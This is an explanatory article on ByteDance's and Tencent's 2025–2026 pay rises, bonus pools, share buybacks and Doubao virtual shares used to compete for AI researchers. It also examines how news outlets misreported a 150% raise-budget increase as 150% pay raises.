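# ByteDance and Tencent's pay rises and hiring offers for AI staff, 2025–2026

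## What was announced, and who are ByteDance and Tencent?

On 19 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns the video app TikTok, told its employees that it would spend 35% more on bonuses than in the previous year and 150% more on pay rises. Eight days earlier, journalists had reported that its rival Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, was offering ByteDance's artificial intelligence (AI) researchers double their salaries to switch companies. Both companies build large language models, the software behind chatbots, and want people who know how to train them. English-language news sites combined the two stories around the new year, and some misreported the 150% increase in ByteDance's budget for raises as raises of up to 150%.

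### The two companies

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo started ByteDance in 2012 in a rented apartment in Zhongguancun, a technology district of Beijing. Their first hit was Toutiao, an app that collects news. The company became a giant through short videos, launching Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok, the version for other countries, a year later. By late 2025 TikTok had more than 1.5 billion monthly users, according to the Fortune profile *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* (Gordon, 2025). ByteDance's shares are not traded on any stock exchange, and it does not disclose its results. Gordon relied on media reports for its revenue (about $155 billion) and yearly profit (about $33 billion).

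ByteDance released its chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023. A team called Seed builds the models behind it. Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, joined in February 2025 to lead Seed's basic research. By the end of 2025 Doubao was China's most used AI app, though estimates of its audience vary. Gordon put its monthly users at 157 million, while Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) gave a figure of 227 million for December. People familiar with ByteDance's internal data told TechNode (2025) that more than 100 million people used the app each day.

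ByteDance had a large audience, but Gordon wrote that the title of most powerful Chinese model usually went to DeepSeek, Alibaba or a startup such as Moonshot AI. The analyst Grace Shao told Gordon that ByteDance was stronger in images and video than in text. An AI-generated digest that accompanies the Caixin article puts ByteDance's AI budget for 2026 at nearly 160 billion yuan (about $24 billion). More than half of that was for chips, and about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) was for recruiting AI specialists and funding research and development. All conversions from yuan here use the September 2026 rate of 6.74 yuan to the dollar.

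Tencent is the older company. Ma Huateng, also known as Pony Ma, founded it in 1998. It is based in Shenzhen, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. Video games are one of its main businesses. WeChat, its best-known product, combines messaging with payments, shopping and other services. Tencent's family of AI models, Hunyuan, powers an assistant called Yuanbao. In May 2025, according to the business school IMD, Tencent set up one department for large language models and another for models that also handle images and sound. It also tripled its capital spending to expand its data centres and computing capacity.

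Those efforts had not yet won Tencent many users. KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025) reported that the research firm QuestMobile counted 155 million weekly users for Doubao in December 2025, nearly twice as many as for DeepSeek's app. Yuanbao came third with 20.84 million, according to the same research, cited in GMT8 Press' *In the domestic market, AI large models "dig powder"* (2025). Doubao therefore had more than seven times as many users as Yuanbao. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Tencent as a step behind its rivals. In May 2026, Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek had 130 million, with no Tencent app in the top tier, according to QuestMobile figures published by TechNode (2026).

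### How a pay package is built up

An employee of a large Chinese technology company typically earns a monthly salary and a yearly bonus, and many also receive options or shares. Companies often express the bonus in months of salary, so a year's pay may be described as "19 salaries". Wallstreetcn's *The salary increase wave for all giants* (2025) describes how this works at the online retailer JD.com. In its departments on 19 salaries, an employee rated B+ receives twelve monthly salaries and a bonus worth seven more. The bonus is nine months' salary for an A and ten for an A+, which brings the A+ total to 22 salaries for the year.

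ByteDance also ties the bonus to a performance rating. Its scale has eight grades for most staff, and the fifth from the top is M, for "meets expectations". Two employees told the South China Morning Post in 2024 that an M usually brought a bonus of three months' salary. ByteDance advertised up to 60,000 yuan a month for new graduates in jobs such as model algorithm engineer, according to Wallstreetcn. If the same rule applied, a graduate on that salary with an M would earn 720,000 yuan a year in salary and 180,000 yuan in bonus, a total of 900,000 yuan (about $134,000) before any options.

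Options are rights to buy company shares at a set price. Restricted stock units, or RSUs, are promises of the shares themselves. A person's total package is their yearly pay from all sources, including salary, bonus and any options or RSUs. For senior researchers, options can matter more than salary, but their value is uncertain if the company's shares have no market price. When ByteDance hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported a package that could average 100 million yuan a year (about $14.8 million), "depending on the valuation of stock options" (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*).

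Wang converted that sum to $14.7 million, which implies a rate of 6.80 yuan to the dollar. A January 2026 China Daily article, reprinted in The Star as *Massive year-end bonuses at Chinese internet, tech companies* (2026), used a rate of about 6.98. Published dollar figures for the same yuan salary can therefore differ by a few per cent.

### The events of December 2025

Juro Osawa, Qianer Liu and Jing Yang published the first report on 11 December in The Information, a subscription news site. They wrote that Tencent had seemed mostly on the sidelines of the AI race for the past couple of years. According to a one-line summary of the report in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, Tencent had in recent months aggressively hired AI researchers from ByteDance, including by offering to double their salaries, and had reorganised its AI team. The claim rests on unnamed sources. It is plausible, given what Tencent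 did next, but no company document supports the doubled salary offers.

On 17 December Tencent publicly announced its reorganisation. It appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist and head of two departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for large language models. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that Yao answers to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as chief scientist, and to Lu Shan, who runs the Technology Engineering Group, as head of the departments. Caixin described both departments as newly established, although IMD dates a Large Language Model Department to May. The infrastructure department does seem to have been new, and MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, also called it new.

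ByteDance's email followed on 19 December. Lv (2025), in *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%*, reported its contents the same day for Yicai, a Chinese business news service. The main points were:

- ByteDance would increase its bonus pool for 2025, the total it sets aside for bonuses, by 35%. The pool includes options granted for performance.
- It would increase "salary adjustment investment" by 150%. This raise budget covers increases in base salary for all employees and additional ones for key roles, high performers and promoted staff. It also covers the higher social insurance and housing fund contributions that follow from them.
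- It would lift both the minimum and the maximum total package at every job level.

ByteDance said it aimed to offer pay "leading among top-tier peers" in every market where it operates. According to Lv, the company had never before used that phrase about all its global markets in a message to staff. The email went to employees worldwide, and the raise budget was for all of them, not just AI researchers. Wallstreetcn added that the company wanted to keep its best people and attract new ones from around the world.

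These figures are better supported than those for Tencent's offers because they come from an internal company document that separate outlets described in closely matching terms. However, ByteDance and its subsidiary TikTok had made no official statement about the document by 24 December, according to Storyboard18, an Indian trade news site. Neither Lv nor Wallstreetcn gave the size of the bonus pool or the raise budget in yuan.

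Going by the dates, ByteDance's email could have been a response to Tencent, but nothing that Lv or Wallstreetcn quoted from it mentions Tencent, and ByteDance was setting the rewards for its yearly performance review anyway. Other employers were raising pay in the same weeks. JD.com said on 25 December that its spending on year-end bonuses would rise by more than 70%. China's leaders had called for higher household incomes at their annual economic conference that month, and Zhu Keli, founding director of the China Institute of New Economy, saw the larger bonuses as a direct response, according to the China Daily article that The Star reprinted. Zhu also mentioned the battle for core talent, and both explanations could be true.

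### How a budget became a pay rise

The first reports correctly described the 150% as an increase in the budget for salary rises. Lv defined that budget explicitly, and TMTPost (2025) repeated the definition almost word for word on 22 December. On 31 December, *AI Talent War Intensifies as Tech Giants Offers Huge Bonuses* (2025), from the Singapore technology site tech360.tv, also described the increase correctly and credited the figures to The Paper, a Shanghai news site.

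A day earlier, the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases*, had begun to change the meaning. Its writer, Jowi Morales, credited the South China Morning Post and correctly wrote in the body that ByteDance was "allocating 150% more for future salary increases". But the headline presented 150% as the size of the raises, rather than the growth in the budget for them. It also applied the figure to both companies, although Tencent had announced nothing of the kind, and described a bonus pool that was 35% larger as "35% bonuses".

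On 3 January the error appeared in the text itself, when Aliyeva wrote in *Chinese giants pay big to attract AI specialists*, for the Azerbaijani site Azernews, that ByteDance was planning "a future salary increase of up to 150%". The article attributes the story only to "sources". Aliyeva very probably worked from the Tom's Hardware article or a copy of it, because both cover the same points in the same order: the 35% and the 150%, Tencent's offers, Yao's appointment, and the 100,000 technology workers who lost their jobs in the first half of 2025. It is less certain that the South China Morning Post had earlier drawn on The Paper, but this would explain why Morales and tech360.tv combined the same facts within a day of each other while crediting different outlets.

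| Date | Outlet | What rose, or would rise, by 150% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December | Yicai (Lv) | "Spending on salary adjustments" |
| 26 December | Wallstreetcn | "salary adjustment investment"; elsewhere in the article just "salary adjustments" |
| 30 December | Tom's Hardware, headline | Pay itself: "150% pay increases" |
| 30 December | Tom's Hardware, body | Money allocated for future raises |
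| 31 December | tech360.tv | The budget for salary rises |
| 3 January | Azernews (Aliyeva) | Salaries, by "up to 150%" |
| 9 January | The Star, from China Daily | Spending on salary adjustments |

A 150% raise would increase a monthly salary from 60,000 yuan to 150,000, but a 150% increase in ByteDance's budget for raises doesn't determine any individual's raise, because the company still decides how to divide the money.

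In a separate line of reports that began with Business Insider, a percentage that Lv had applied to a pool of money again became an increase for individuals. Storyboard18's retelling said ByteDance would raise its overall spending on rewards by about 50% and bonuses for strong performers by 35%. Storyboard18 also reported that only employees with high performance ratings would benefit, whereas Lv listed raises for all employees. Lv's version deserves more weight on this point because it defines the raise budget, while Storyboard18's is a second-hand summary.

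The claim about Tencent also changed between reports. According to the summary of the original report, Tencent was offering to double researchers' salaries, and Morales kept that wording. The tech360.tv article says the offers "frequently double their existing pay packages". For a researcher with a salary of 1 million yuan and options worth another 1 million a year, doubling the salary adds 1 million yuan, while doubling the package adds 2 million.

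## What do ByteDance's 35% and 150% figures mean?

Both figures compare the money ByteDance set aside for one yearly performance review with the amount for the previous review. Neither amount is public, so the percentages alone aren't enough to work out anyone's raise or bonus. Examples with invented amounts can still show how large a raise could be under these figures.

News outlets give different years for the increase. Lv wrote of bonuses for 2025, while The Hans India's *ByteDance Plans 50% Bonus Hike in 2026* put the increase a year later. Both very probably refer to the same bonuses, because ByteDance pays each year's bonus after reviewing that year's work. In 2024, for example, Feng's *ByteDance raises annual bonus for high-performing employees* reported that staff had just started to receive their bonuses for the previous year.

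The Hans India and Storyboard18 both summarised the same Business Insider report about an internal memo. The memo is probably the email of 19 December or another version of it. ByteDance sent both the memo and the email to staff worldwide, the 35% figure appears in each, and the ten new job levels that The Hans India mentions belong to the same round of changes. However, the two Indian outlets are second-hand sources for the Business Insider report, and they differ on some points.

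### The bonus pool

Suppose a company has 100 employees and a bonus pool of 1,000, or 10 per person. If the pool grows by 35% to 1,350 and headcount stays the same, the average bonus also rises by 35%, to 13.5. If headcount has grown to 105, the average rises by about 29%, to 12.86. If headcount has fallen to 95, the average rises by about 42%. ByteDance had about 110,000 employees in 2024 and was cutting jobs at the time, according to Feng. Lv gave no newer headcount.

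ByteDance does not divide the pool equally. According to The Hans India, it planned to spend 35% more on bonuses for employees rated M or above, and those rated E, for "exceeds expectations", could expect a larger increase. This account is more precise than Storyboard18's, which limited the gains to high performers, and its threshold is lower, since only three of the eight grades are below M. In 2024, ByteDance paid a supplement to everyone rated M or higher, and Feng wrote that it covered "a significant portion" of the workforce.

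A larger increase for staff with an E leaves less for everyone else. Suppose staff with an E received 30 of an old pool of 100. If ByteDance gives them 50% more, they take 45 of the new pool of 135, which leaves 90 for the other employees, 29% more than the 70 they shared before. To give the others the full 35%, ByteDance would need a pool of 139.5. An employee with an M could therefore get less than a 35% increase, unless ByteDance made up the difference by cutting the bonuses of people with lower ratings.

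Individual bonuses also depend on how many people receive each rating. The Hans India reported that TikTok had changed its reviews in 2024 to spread out the scores, and that ByteDance encouraged managers to give low ratings where they saw reason to. Suppose only people rated M or better receive a bonus, and their number falls from 90 to 80 out of 100. With a 35% larger bonus pool, their average bonus would rise by 52%, while ten people who used to receive a bonus would get nothing.

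If the usual three-month bonus for an M grew at the same rate as the pool, it would now be worth about four months' salary. The bonus for the graduate on 60,000 yuan a month in the earlier example would rise by 63,000 yuan, to 243,000 (about $36,000). Feng put the much smaller 2024 supplement at 5% to 15% of the original bonus, which would have given the same graduate an extra 9,000 to 27,000 yuan.

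The Hans India and Storyboard18 reported that ByteDance would also pay a larger part of bonuses in cash in the new round. It had paid the 2024 supplement in options by default and in cash only in certain cases. They linked the change to a plan to move part of TikTok's American business into a joint venture with outside investors, including the software company Oracle. Employees did not know how the deal would affect the value of their shares or how easily they could sell them. One employee told Business Insider that the cash was likely to please staff who wanted immediate, predictable rewards.

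Lv, however, reported that ByteDance had promised stronger option incentives. Both accounts can be right because the pool was growing. For example, an old pool of 100 might have held 60 in cash and 40 in options. If cash makes up 65% of the new pool of 135, employees receive about 88 in cash and 47 in options, more of each than before. The options fall below the old 40 only if cash exceeds about 70% of the new pool. ByteDance has not published the actual split.

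### The raise budget

Suppose a company pays 1,000 a year in salaries and set aside 40 for raises last year. The average raise was then at most 4%. If the company increases this budget by 150%, it adds 60 and has 100 to spend, so the average raise can be at most 10%. A 10% raise would take a salary of 60,000 yuan a month to 66,000.

The company would need far more money to give the "150% pay increases" in the Tom's Hardware headline. Raising the average salary by 150% would take a raise budget of 1,500, or one and a half times its total salaries. If that budget were itself 150% larger than the previous year's, the company would have spent 600 on raises the year before, for an average raise of 60%.

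The average raise in the example is below 10%, because the budget must also cover higher contributions to social insurance and to the housing fund, a compulsory savings scheme that helps employees buy homes. If every 100 yuan of raises costs the company another 20 yuan in contributions, a budget of 100 yuan pays for only about 83 yuan of raises, and the average raise is about 8.3%.

Few employees would get exactly the average, because ByteDance gives some staff more than the general raise. Suppose the company in the example has 100 employees who earn 10 each. It spends 15 of its budget of 100 on contributions and 30 on a general raise of 3%, which leaves 55. If it divides the 55 among 20 people, each gets another 27.5%, for a total raise of 30.5%. The other 80 get 3%. With the old budget of 40, divided in the same proportions, those 20 would have received 12.2% and the rest 1.2%.

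A raise also commits a company for longer than a bonus does. ByteDance can shrink its bonus pool after a bad year, but reversing a raise would be much harder. Bonuses depend on monthly salary, so a raise makes later bonuses larger too. A 10% raise for the graduate on 60,000 yuan a month adds 72,000 yuan to a year's salary and 18,000 to a three-month bonus. ByteDance would owe that 90,000 yuan (about $13,400) again in each later year that the graduate stayed and earned the same rating.

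### "1.5 times" in Chinese

The 150% figure is a translation of a Chinese phrase with two possible readings. Wallstreetcn's 王 (2026), in *字节调整绩效规则 加大半年激励* ("ByteDance adjusts its performance rules and increases half-year incentives"), wrote "调薪投入较上周期提升1.5倍", which literally means that investment in pay adjustments rises 1.5 times compared with the previous cycle. The character 倍 (*bei*) means a multiple of the original amount.

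In strict usage, a budget that rises by 1.5 *bei* grows by 1.5 times its original size, so 40 becomes 100. A writer would add 到 (*dao*, "to") to say that the budget rose *to* 1.5 times its original size, so 40 becomes 60. But some writers ignore this distinction, and English phrases such as "1.5 times more" are similarly ambiguous. The ambiguity remains in the English version of Wallstreetcn's December article, where salary adjustments "have risen by 1.5 times".

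Lv took the phrase in its strict sense and wrote 150%. The same figure in TMTPost's *ByteDance to Boost Employee Pay, Lifting 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (2025) is no independent confirmation, because TMTPost was relaying Yicai's report. The choice makes a large difference to the raises that ByteDance could afford:

| Old raise budget, as a share of all salaries | Highest possible average raise if the budget grew to 2.5 times its size | Highest possible average raise if it grew to 1.5 times its size |
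|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% |
| 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 6% | 15% | 9% |

The Business Insider memo helps to choose between the two readings. Storyboard18 described its figure of around 50% as an increase in overall spending on rewards, including raises and bonuses. The Hans India called it a 50% increase in the "global incentive pool" and, in its headline, a "bonus hike". Storyboard18's description fits the other figures better, since a single bonus pool cannot grow by both 35% and 50% at the same time.

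Call the old bonus pool 100 and the old raise budget R. If the raise budget grew to 2.5 times its size and total spending grew by half, then:

135 + 2.5R = 1.5 × (100 + R)

The solution is R = 15, so the old raise budget would have been 15% of the size of the old bonus pool. If the raise budget grew only to 1.5 times its size, the equation would be 135 + 1.5R = 150 + 1.5R, which has no solution. When bonuses grow by 35% and the raise budget by 50%, the total must grow by more than 35% but less than 50%.

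| | Before | After, if raises grew to 2.5 times | After, if raises grew to 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus pool | 100 | 135 | 135 |
| Raise budget | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Total | 115 | 172.5 | 157.5 |
| Increase in total | | 50% | 37% |

The lower reading is implausible even if "around 50%" was rounded up from 45%. The old raise budget would then have had to be twice as large as the bonus pool. With an ordinary bonus of three months' pay, the pool comes to about a quarter of yearly salaries, so ByteDance would have been spending about half of yearly salaries on raises. The higher reading is more plausible, because any total increase between 45% and 55% would put the old raise budget at between 10% and 21% of the bonus pool.

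It also gives believable raises. If the bonus pool equaled a quarter of yearly salaries, a raise budget of 15% of the pool would have been 3.75% of salaries, close to the 4% in the invented example, and about 9.4% after the increase. The real pool was probably larger, because it includes options and higher ratings bring larger bonuses. If it equaled five months' pay, the raise budget would have gone from about 6% of salaries to about 16%.

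These calculations are inferences, and ByteDance has published none of them. They hold only if the 35%, the 150% and the 50% all cover the same employees and the same kinds of pay. But the raise budget very probably grew to 2.5 times its former size, because the strict meaning of the Chinese, Lv's translation and the total in the memo all support that reading.

### Ten levels, with higher floors and ceilings

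ByteDance gives each employee a job level, and each level has a minimum and a maximum total package. The old system had five grades, divided into ten steps. 王 reports that ByteDance replaced it at the end of 2025 with ten levels, called L1 to L10. Since both systems have ten steps, the new names alone need not have changed anyone's pay, though the higher minimums and maximums could. The Hans India also reported that ByteDance would expect better performance at each level.

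Suppose a level's packages run from 1 million to 2 million yuan a year. A researcher who already earns 2 million can't get more without a promotion or an exception to the rules. If ByteDance raises the maximum to 2.6 million, the researcher's manager can offer up to 600,000 yuan (about $89,000) more at the same level. If the minimum rises from 1 million to 1.2 million, an employee who earns 1.1 million should get at least 100,000 more, provided ByteDance applies the new minimum to existing staff as well as new hires.

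The pay ceiling matters especially for researchers. Companies often reserve their highest levels for people who run large teams, and someone who is very good at training models may not want to run one. A higher ceiling lets ByteDance pay that person more for the same job. It also helps with recruitment, because new hires have to fit into a level too. 王 writes that the higher ceilings and the raises keep ByteDance's starting pay competitive.

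A higher ceiling lets a manager offer more, but the money still has to come from the budget. The new maximum in this example would also be too low to match a rival that offered to double a package of 2 million yuan. ByteDance would have to promote the researcher, make an exception or find another form of reward. Lv did not report the old or new limits, so we cannot tell how often ByteDance would face that problem.

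### A budget for the whole company

Lv linked the email to the competition for AI researchers, both in the article's headline and in its account of the job market, although the December measures applied to all employees, most of whom do not build AI models. Researchers may well be among the "key roles" that were to get additional raises, but Lv did not report which jobs ByteDance counts as key.

Liang Rubo, ByteDance's co-founder and chief executive, later linked pay to AI himself. According to TMTPost's *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*, Liang told an all-hands meeting that the company's theme for 2026 was "Scaling New Heights" and that its AI assistant, Doubao (called Dola abroad), was the highest of those heights. He said the company needed more talented people and stronger incentives to get there. He also promised, much as the email had, to keep pay and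 incentives at a leading level in all major global markets.

That promise is about ByteDance's position relative to other employers, so neither percentage can show whether the company has kept it. If a rival in California pays 1,500 for a job that pays 1,000 at ByteDance, a 10% raise still leaves a gap of 400. ByteDance would also have to decide which companies count as "top-tier peers" in each country, and whether to compare salaries alone or whole packages. Lv did not name the companies or give a method of comparison.

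For a rough estimate, suppose that ByteDance still has 110,000 employees and pays them an average of 500,000 yuan a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Its salaries would total 55 billion yuan a year. A 4% raise budget would be 2.2 billion yuan, and increasing that budget by 150% would bring it to 5.5 billion, adding 3.3 billion yuan (about $490 million) in the first year. 王 cites industry reports that ByteDance would spend more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. Even if the average salary were twice as high, the additional raises would cost less than 4% of that infrastructure spending.

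It is also unknown how much of the money went to AI staff, and the announcement is consistent with very different amounts. Suppose the company that pays 1,000 in salaries and has 100 for raises, ignoring contributions, pays 50 of the 1,000 to its AI researchers. If everyone gets a 10% raise, the researchers receive 5 of the 100. But the company could instead double the researchers' salaries, at a cost of 50, and still give everyone else an average raise of 5.3%, more than the 4% they got the year before.

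## How does ByteDance pay staff in shares?

Because ByteDance is unlisted, it sets the price of employees' options itself and offers to buy their shares back about twice a year. Since October 2025 it has also given some AI employees Doubao shares, whose price depends on its AI business rather than the whole company.

### From grant to cash

An employee first receives a grant of options. These vest in batches, and people who leave before a batch vests normally lose it. After vesting, the employee owns the options but cannot sell the shares on a stock exchange. To get cash, the employee has to wait for ByteDance to announce a buyback and then apply to sell at the price the company sets.

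In January 2024, TechNode reported that ByteDance's employee options would vest every quarter instead of once a year. From 2025, yearly rewards would consist of a bonus of up to three months' salary and, for outstanding performers, additional options.

ByteDance's buyback price was $160 a share in November 2023, according to TechNode. The next two prices come from Kaya Yurieff's *ByteDance Increases Share Price in Latest Employee Buyback* in The Information, and the one after that comes from Bamboo Works' *ByteDance reaches $315 billion valuation in latest share buyback*, which cites Reuters. The 2026 prices come from Wallstreetcn's *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%* ("ByteDance raises option price by about 5%").

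| Date | Price per share for current staff | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $160 | |
| March 2024 | $171 | 7% |
| Later in 2024 | $181 | 6% |
| First half of 2025 | $189.90 | 5% |
| October 2025 | $200.41 | 6% |
| April 2026 | $229.50 | 15% |
| September 2026 | $241.35 | 5% |

Two reports from June 2026 conflict with this series. *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026) ("Seed's Doubao share price said to rise to $14.85"), on the blog 申妈的朋友圈, put the option price at $235.50 that month. *豆包的下一步是拆分吗?* (2026) ("Is a spin-off Doubao's next step?"), published six days later by the Chinese business publication 字母榜, gave the same figure but may have taken it from the blog. The figure is probably wrong, because Wallstreetcn described September's increase as the second of the year and gave $229.50 as the starting point, which leaves no room for a change in June.

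ByteDance offers investors the same price for their shares as it offers employees. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* reported in November 2026 that the company planned to buy up to $6 billion of shares from investors, and TMTPost's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购* ("ByteDance's buyback at a $400 billion valuation") gave the price as $241.35 a share.

An outside buyer might still pay more. In June, 字母榜 also mentioned market talk of private trades that valued ByteDance at $550 billion. November's price and valuation imply about 1.66 billion shares, so a $550 billion valuation would be about $332 a share, 38% more than staff could get in October. This is weak evidence because such talk can be based on a few small trades.

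### How much staff can sell

ByteDance opened its latest staff buyback on 13 October 2026, at $241.35 a share (about 1,626 yuan) before tax. Its letter to employees described the buyback as voluntary and a way to help those who needed cash. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026) ("ByteDance opens a new round of option buybacks") that the limits on what each person could sell depended on the type of option. Package options are part of an employee's agreed pay, performance options reward good reviews, and bonus options come as part of a bonus.

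| Type of option | Sellable at vesting | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Performance, granted before 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Performance, granted from 1 January 2026 | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus | None | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For package and performance options, ByteDance counts the years separately for each batch, starting on the day that batch vests. For bonus options, it counts from the grant's first vesting date.

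An employee with 1,000 newly vested options from a 2025 grant could sell all of them in October for $241,350. Under the new limit on performance options, the same employee with a January 2026 grant could sell only 550, for about $132,700, and would have to keep some of the other 450 for up to three years. Those 450 were worth about $108,600 at October's price. These sums exclude tax and the cost of exercising the options, which ifeng did not report.

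The selling limits apply in addition to the vesting schedule. In April 2026 Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Chinese arm Douyin Group, said that the options of everyone hired by Seed vest over four years, according to Yicai Global (2026). According to ifeng's summary of the October letter, package options granted on joining vest over about five years and performance options over three to four years.

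The letter's figures may describe the time until an employee can sell everything, rather than the time until the options vest. A batch of package options takes exactly five years to go from 50% sellable to 100%, and a batch of new performance options takes three. If this reading is correct and package options vest over four years, a new employee could not sell the last of them until nine years after joining.

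Neither account supports the claim that ByteDance has cut vesting from four years to three, although the figure for performance options comes close. Such a cut would also help employees less than it seems to, because they can at first sell only half of the options that vest each year. Someone with 1,200 package options would have 400 vest each year instead of 300, but could at first sell only 200 of those instead of 150.

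ByteDance used to offer former employees less for their shares than current staff. In the two 2024 buybacks that Yurieff described, it offered former employees about $145 a share when current staff got $171, and about $154 when current staff got $181, a discount of about 15% each time. For October 2026, ifeng reported in its headline that former employees would face no discount, but according to the article's text, only people who had recently left because of changes to the business would get the full price. A researcher who resigns to join Tencent would presumably not qualify. If the old discount still applied, that person would get about $205 a share, or about $36,000 less on 1,000 shares than at the full price.

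### Half-year bonuses

ByteDance reviews its staff twice a year and gives an additional bonus to those rated E or above in the half-year review. Until 2026 it calculated this bonus from monthly salary and paid it all in cash. According to 王 in Wallstreetcn, ByteDance announced on 8 July 2026 that it would calculate the bonus from monthly salary plus the monthly value of options or restricted stock units (RSUs). It would pay 25% of the bonus in cash and 75% in performance options or RSUs.

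Take an employee with a salary of 100,000 yuan a month, options worth 50,000 a month and a bonus of three months:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly amount used for the bonus | 100,000 yuan | 150,000 yuan |
| Total bonus | 300,000 yuan | 450,000 yuan |
| Paid in cash | 300,000 yuan | 112,500 yuan |
| Paid in options or RSUs | None | 337,500 yuan |

The bonus rises by 50% to about $67,000, but its cash portion falls by 62.5%. The cash and the shares both vest in equal monthly amounts.

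The employee's new bonus contains 187,500 yuan less cash and 337,500 yuan more in options, so it is better for anyone who values an option at more than about 56% of ByteDance's price. Employees without any options in their regular pay would still get a bonus of 300,000 yuan, but 225,000 of it would be in options instead of cash, so they would gain only if they valued an option at more than ByteDance's full price. An employee would need monthly options worth three times their salary to get as much cash as before.

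The buyback rules help offset the loss of cash. If October's limits also apply to later buybacks, the employee in the table could sell 55% of the new options once they vest, for 185,625 yuan at an unchanged price. Adding the cash part brings the total to 298,125 yuan, almost the same as the old bonus. The employee could sell the remaining options, worth 151,875 yuan at the same price, over the following three years. So this employee mostly has to wait longer for the original amount, and takes a risk on the share price in exchange for the extra money.

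The notice also affected who would get the bonus. ByteDance had always considered its company values, which it calls "ByteStyle", and its leadership principles for managers. Now, if an employee's overall rating matched the rating for their work, an especially strong or weak record on the values or leadership principles could raise or lower the overall rating. For someone on the border of an E, that could decide whether they received the 450,000 yuan.

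Wang saw the change as a way to keep good people while ByteDance spent heavily on AI infrastructure. Paying in options saves cash in the short run, but ByteDance has to find the money when staff sell. If its share price keeps rising, the company will pay more than the cash bonus would have cost. The July change also contrasted with the yearly bonuses announced in December, for which The Hans India and Storyboard18 had reported a larger cash share.

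### Doubao shares

In October 2025 ByteDance began a pilot in Seed called the Doubao long-term incentive plan, according to 申妈的朋友圈. Employees receive virtual shares in the business built around its Doubao models, and ByteDance buys them back much as it does ordinary options. The shares are a promise from ByteDance to pay according to a price it sets for its AI business, and they don't give the holder ownership of any company.

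The first grants were at $10 a share. ByteDance has raised the price three times since then:

| Date | Doubao shares | ByteDance options |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $10 | $200.41 |
| April 2026 | $13.08 | $229.50 |
| June 2026 | $14.85 | $229.50 |
| August to September 2026 | $17.02 | $241.35 |
| Increase over the whole period | 70% | 20% |

The August price appeared in 大厂日爆's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元,并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) ("ByteDance moves Doubao share price to $17.02 and opens a window to swap cash for them"), an article based on inside information. Yicai reported the same price that day, and the financial site Eastmoney reprinted its article. 大厂日爆 calculated that Doubao shares were rising about twice as fast as ByteDance's options, but it compared two different periods. From April to early September, Doubao shares rose 30% and the options rose 5%, so the shares rose about six times as fast.

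Only a minority of staff can get Doubao shares. 大厂日爆 listed as eligible the teams in Seed that train large models, including image models, and people who work on the main Doubao app in Flow, ByteDance's division for AI products. Some employees elsewhere also qualify if their work depends closely on the Doubao models, such as those working on Ark, the service through which other companies use the models. Seed's job advertisements also offer the shares to some new graduates and outstanding interns, according to the commentary *豆包,字节的新赔率* (2026) ("Doubao, ByteDance's new odds") by 氪研社. The advertisements promise that people who join earlier have a better chance of sharing in the growth.

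In May 2026, ByteDance gave Seed employees around the world the option to buy Doubao shares at $13, according to Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times story of 26 May. ByteDance had never before issued shares linked to a single part of its business. The newspaper presented the offer as a reaction to Tencent and other rivals hiring away important members of Seed. A second summary, by the website AI Directory, attributed the account to four people familiar with the plan.

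A person familiar with the matter soon denied to National Business Daily that Seed had opened a subscription for the shares, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*. Eligible employees could instead choose to take their year-end bonus in Doubao shares, the person said. 申妈的朋友圈 later described the May offer in the same way. The two versions are closer than they seem, because an employee who gives up $13,000 of bonus for 1,000 shares has in effect bought them at $13 each. But in Jiemian's version, staff were not paying out of their savings.

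In August ByteDance let eligible employees swap some of their regular cash pay for Doubao shares. The limit was 20% for some staff at levels L2 and L3, and 25% or 30% for some at L3 and L4. The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* described these limits as percentages of cash salary, whereas 大厂日爆's wording suggests percentages of the total package. ByteDance also increased its grants of Doubao shares, to about 5% of the total package for some employees.

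If the limit applies to the package, someone on 1 million yuan a year could receive a grant of Doubao shares worth 50,000 yuan, but could hold up to 200,000 yuan's worth by giving up cash. At $17.02 each, 200,000 yuan buys about 1,740 shares. Those shares would be worth about 154,000 yuan if the price fell back to April's $13.08, or 260,000 yuan if it rose another 30% from $17.02.

### The case for Doubao shares, and the risks

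A researcher who improves Doubao adds little to the price of an ordinary ByteDance option, because TikTok, Douyin, advertising and online shopping make up so much of the company. If better models added $10 billion to the value of the AI business, ByteDance would gain 2.5% at a valuation of $400 billion. The AI business alone would gain 20% if it were worth $50 billion, a figure invented for this example. Staff who improve the models can therefore gain much more from Doubao shares than from ordinary ByteDance options.

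Startups can't match ByteDance's cash or computing power, but they already offer early employees shares that might multiply in value. 氪研社 argues that ByteDance wants to offer the same chance inside a large company. Li Liang encouraged this idea in April, when he said that some Seed employees might make several hundred million yuan after four years if the business did well enough.

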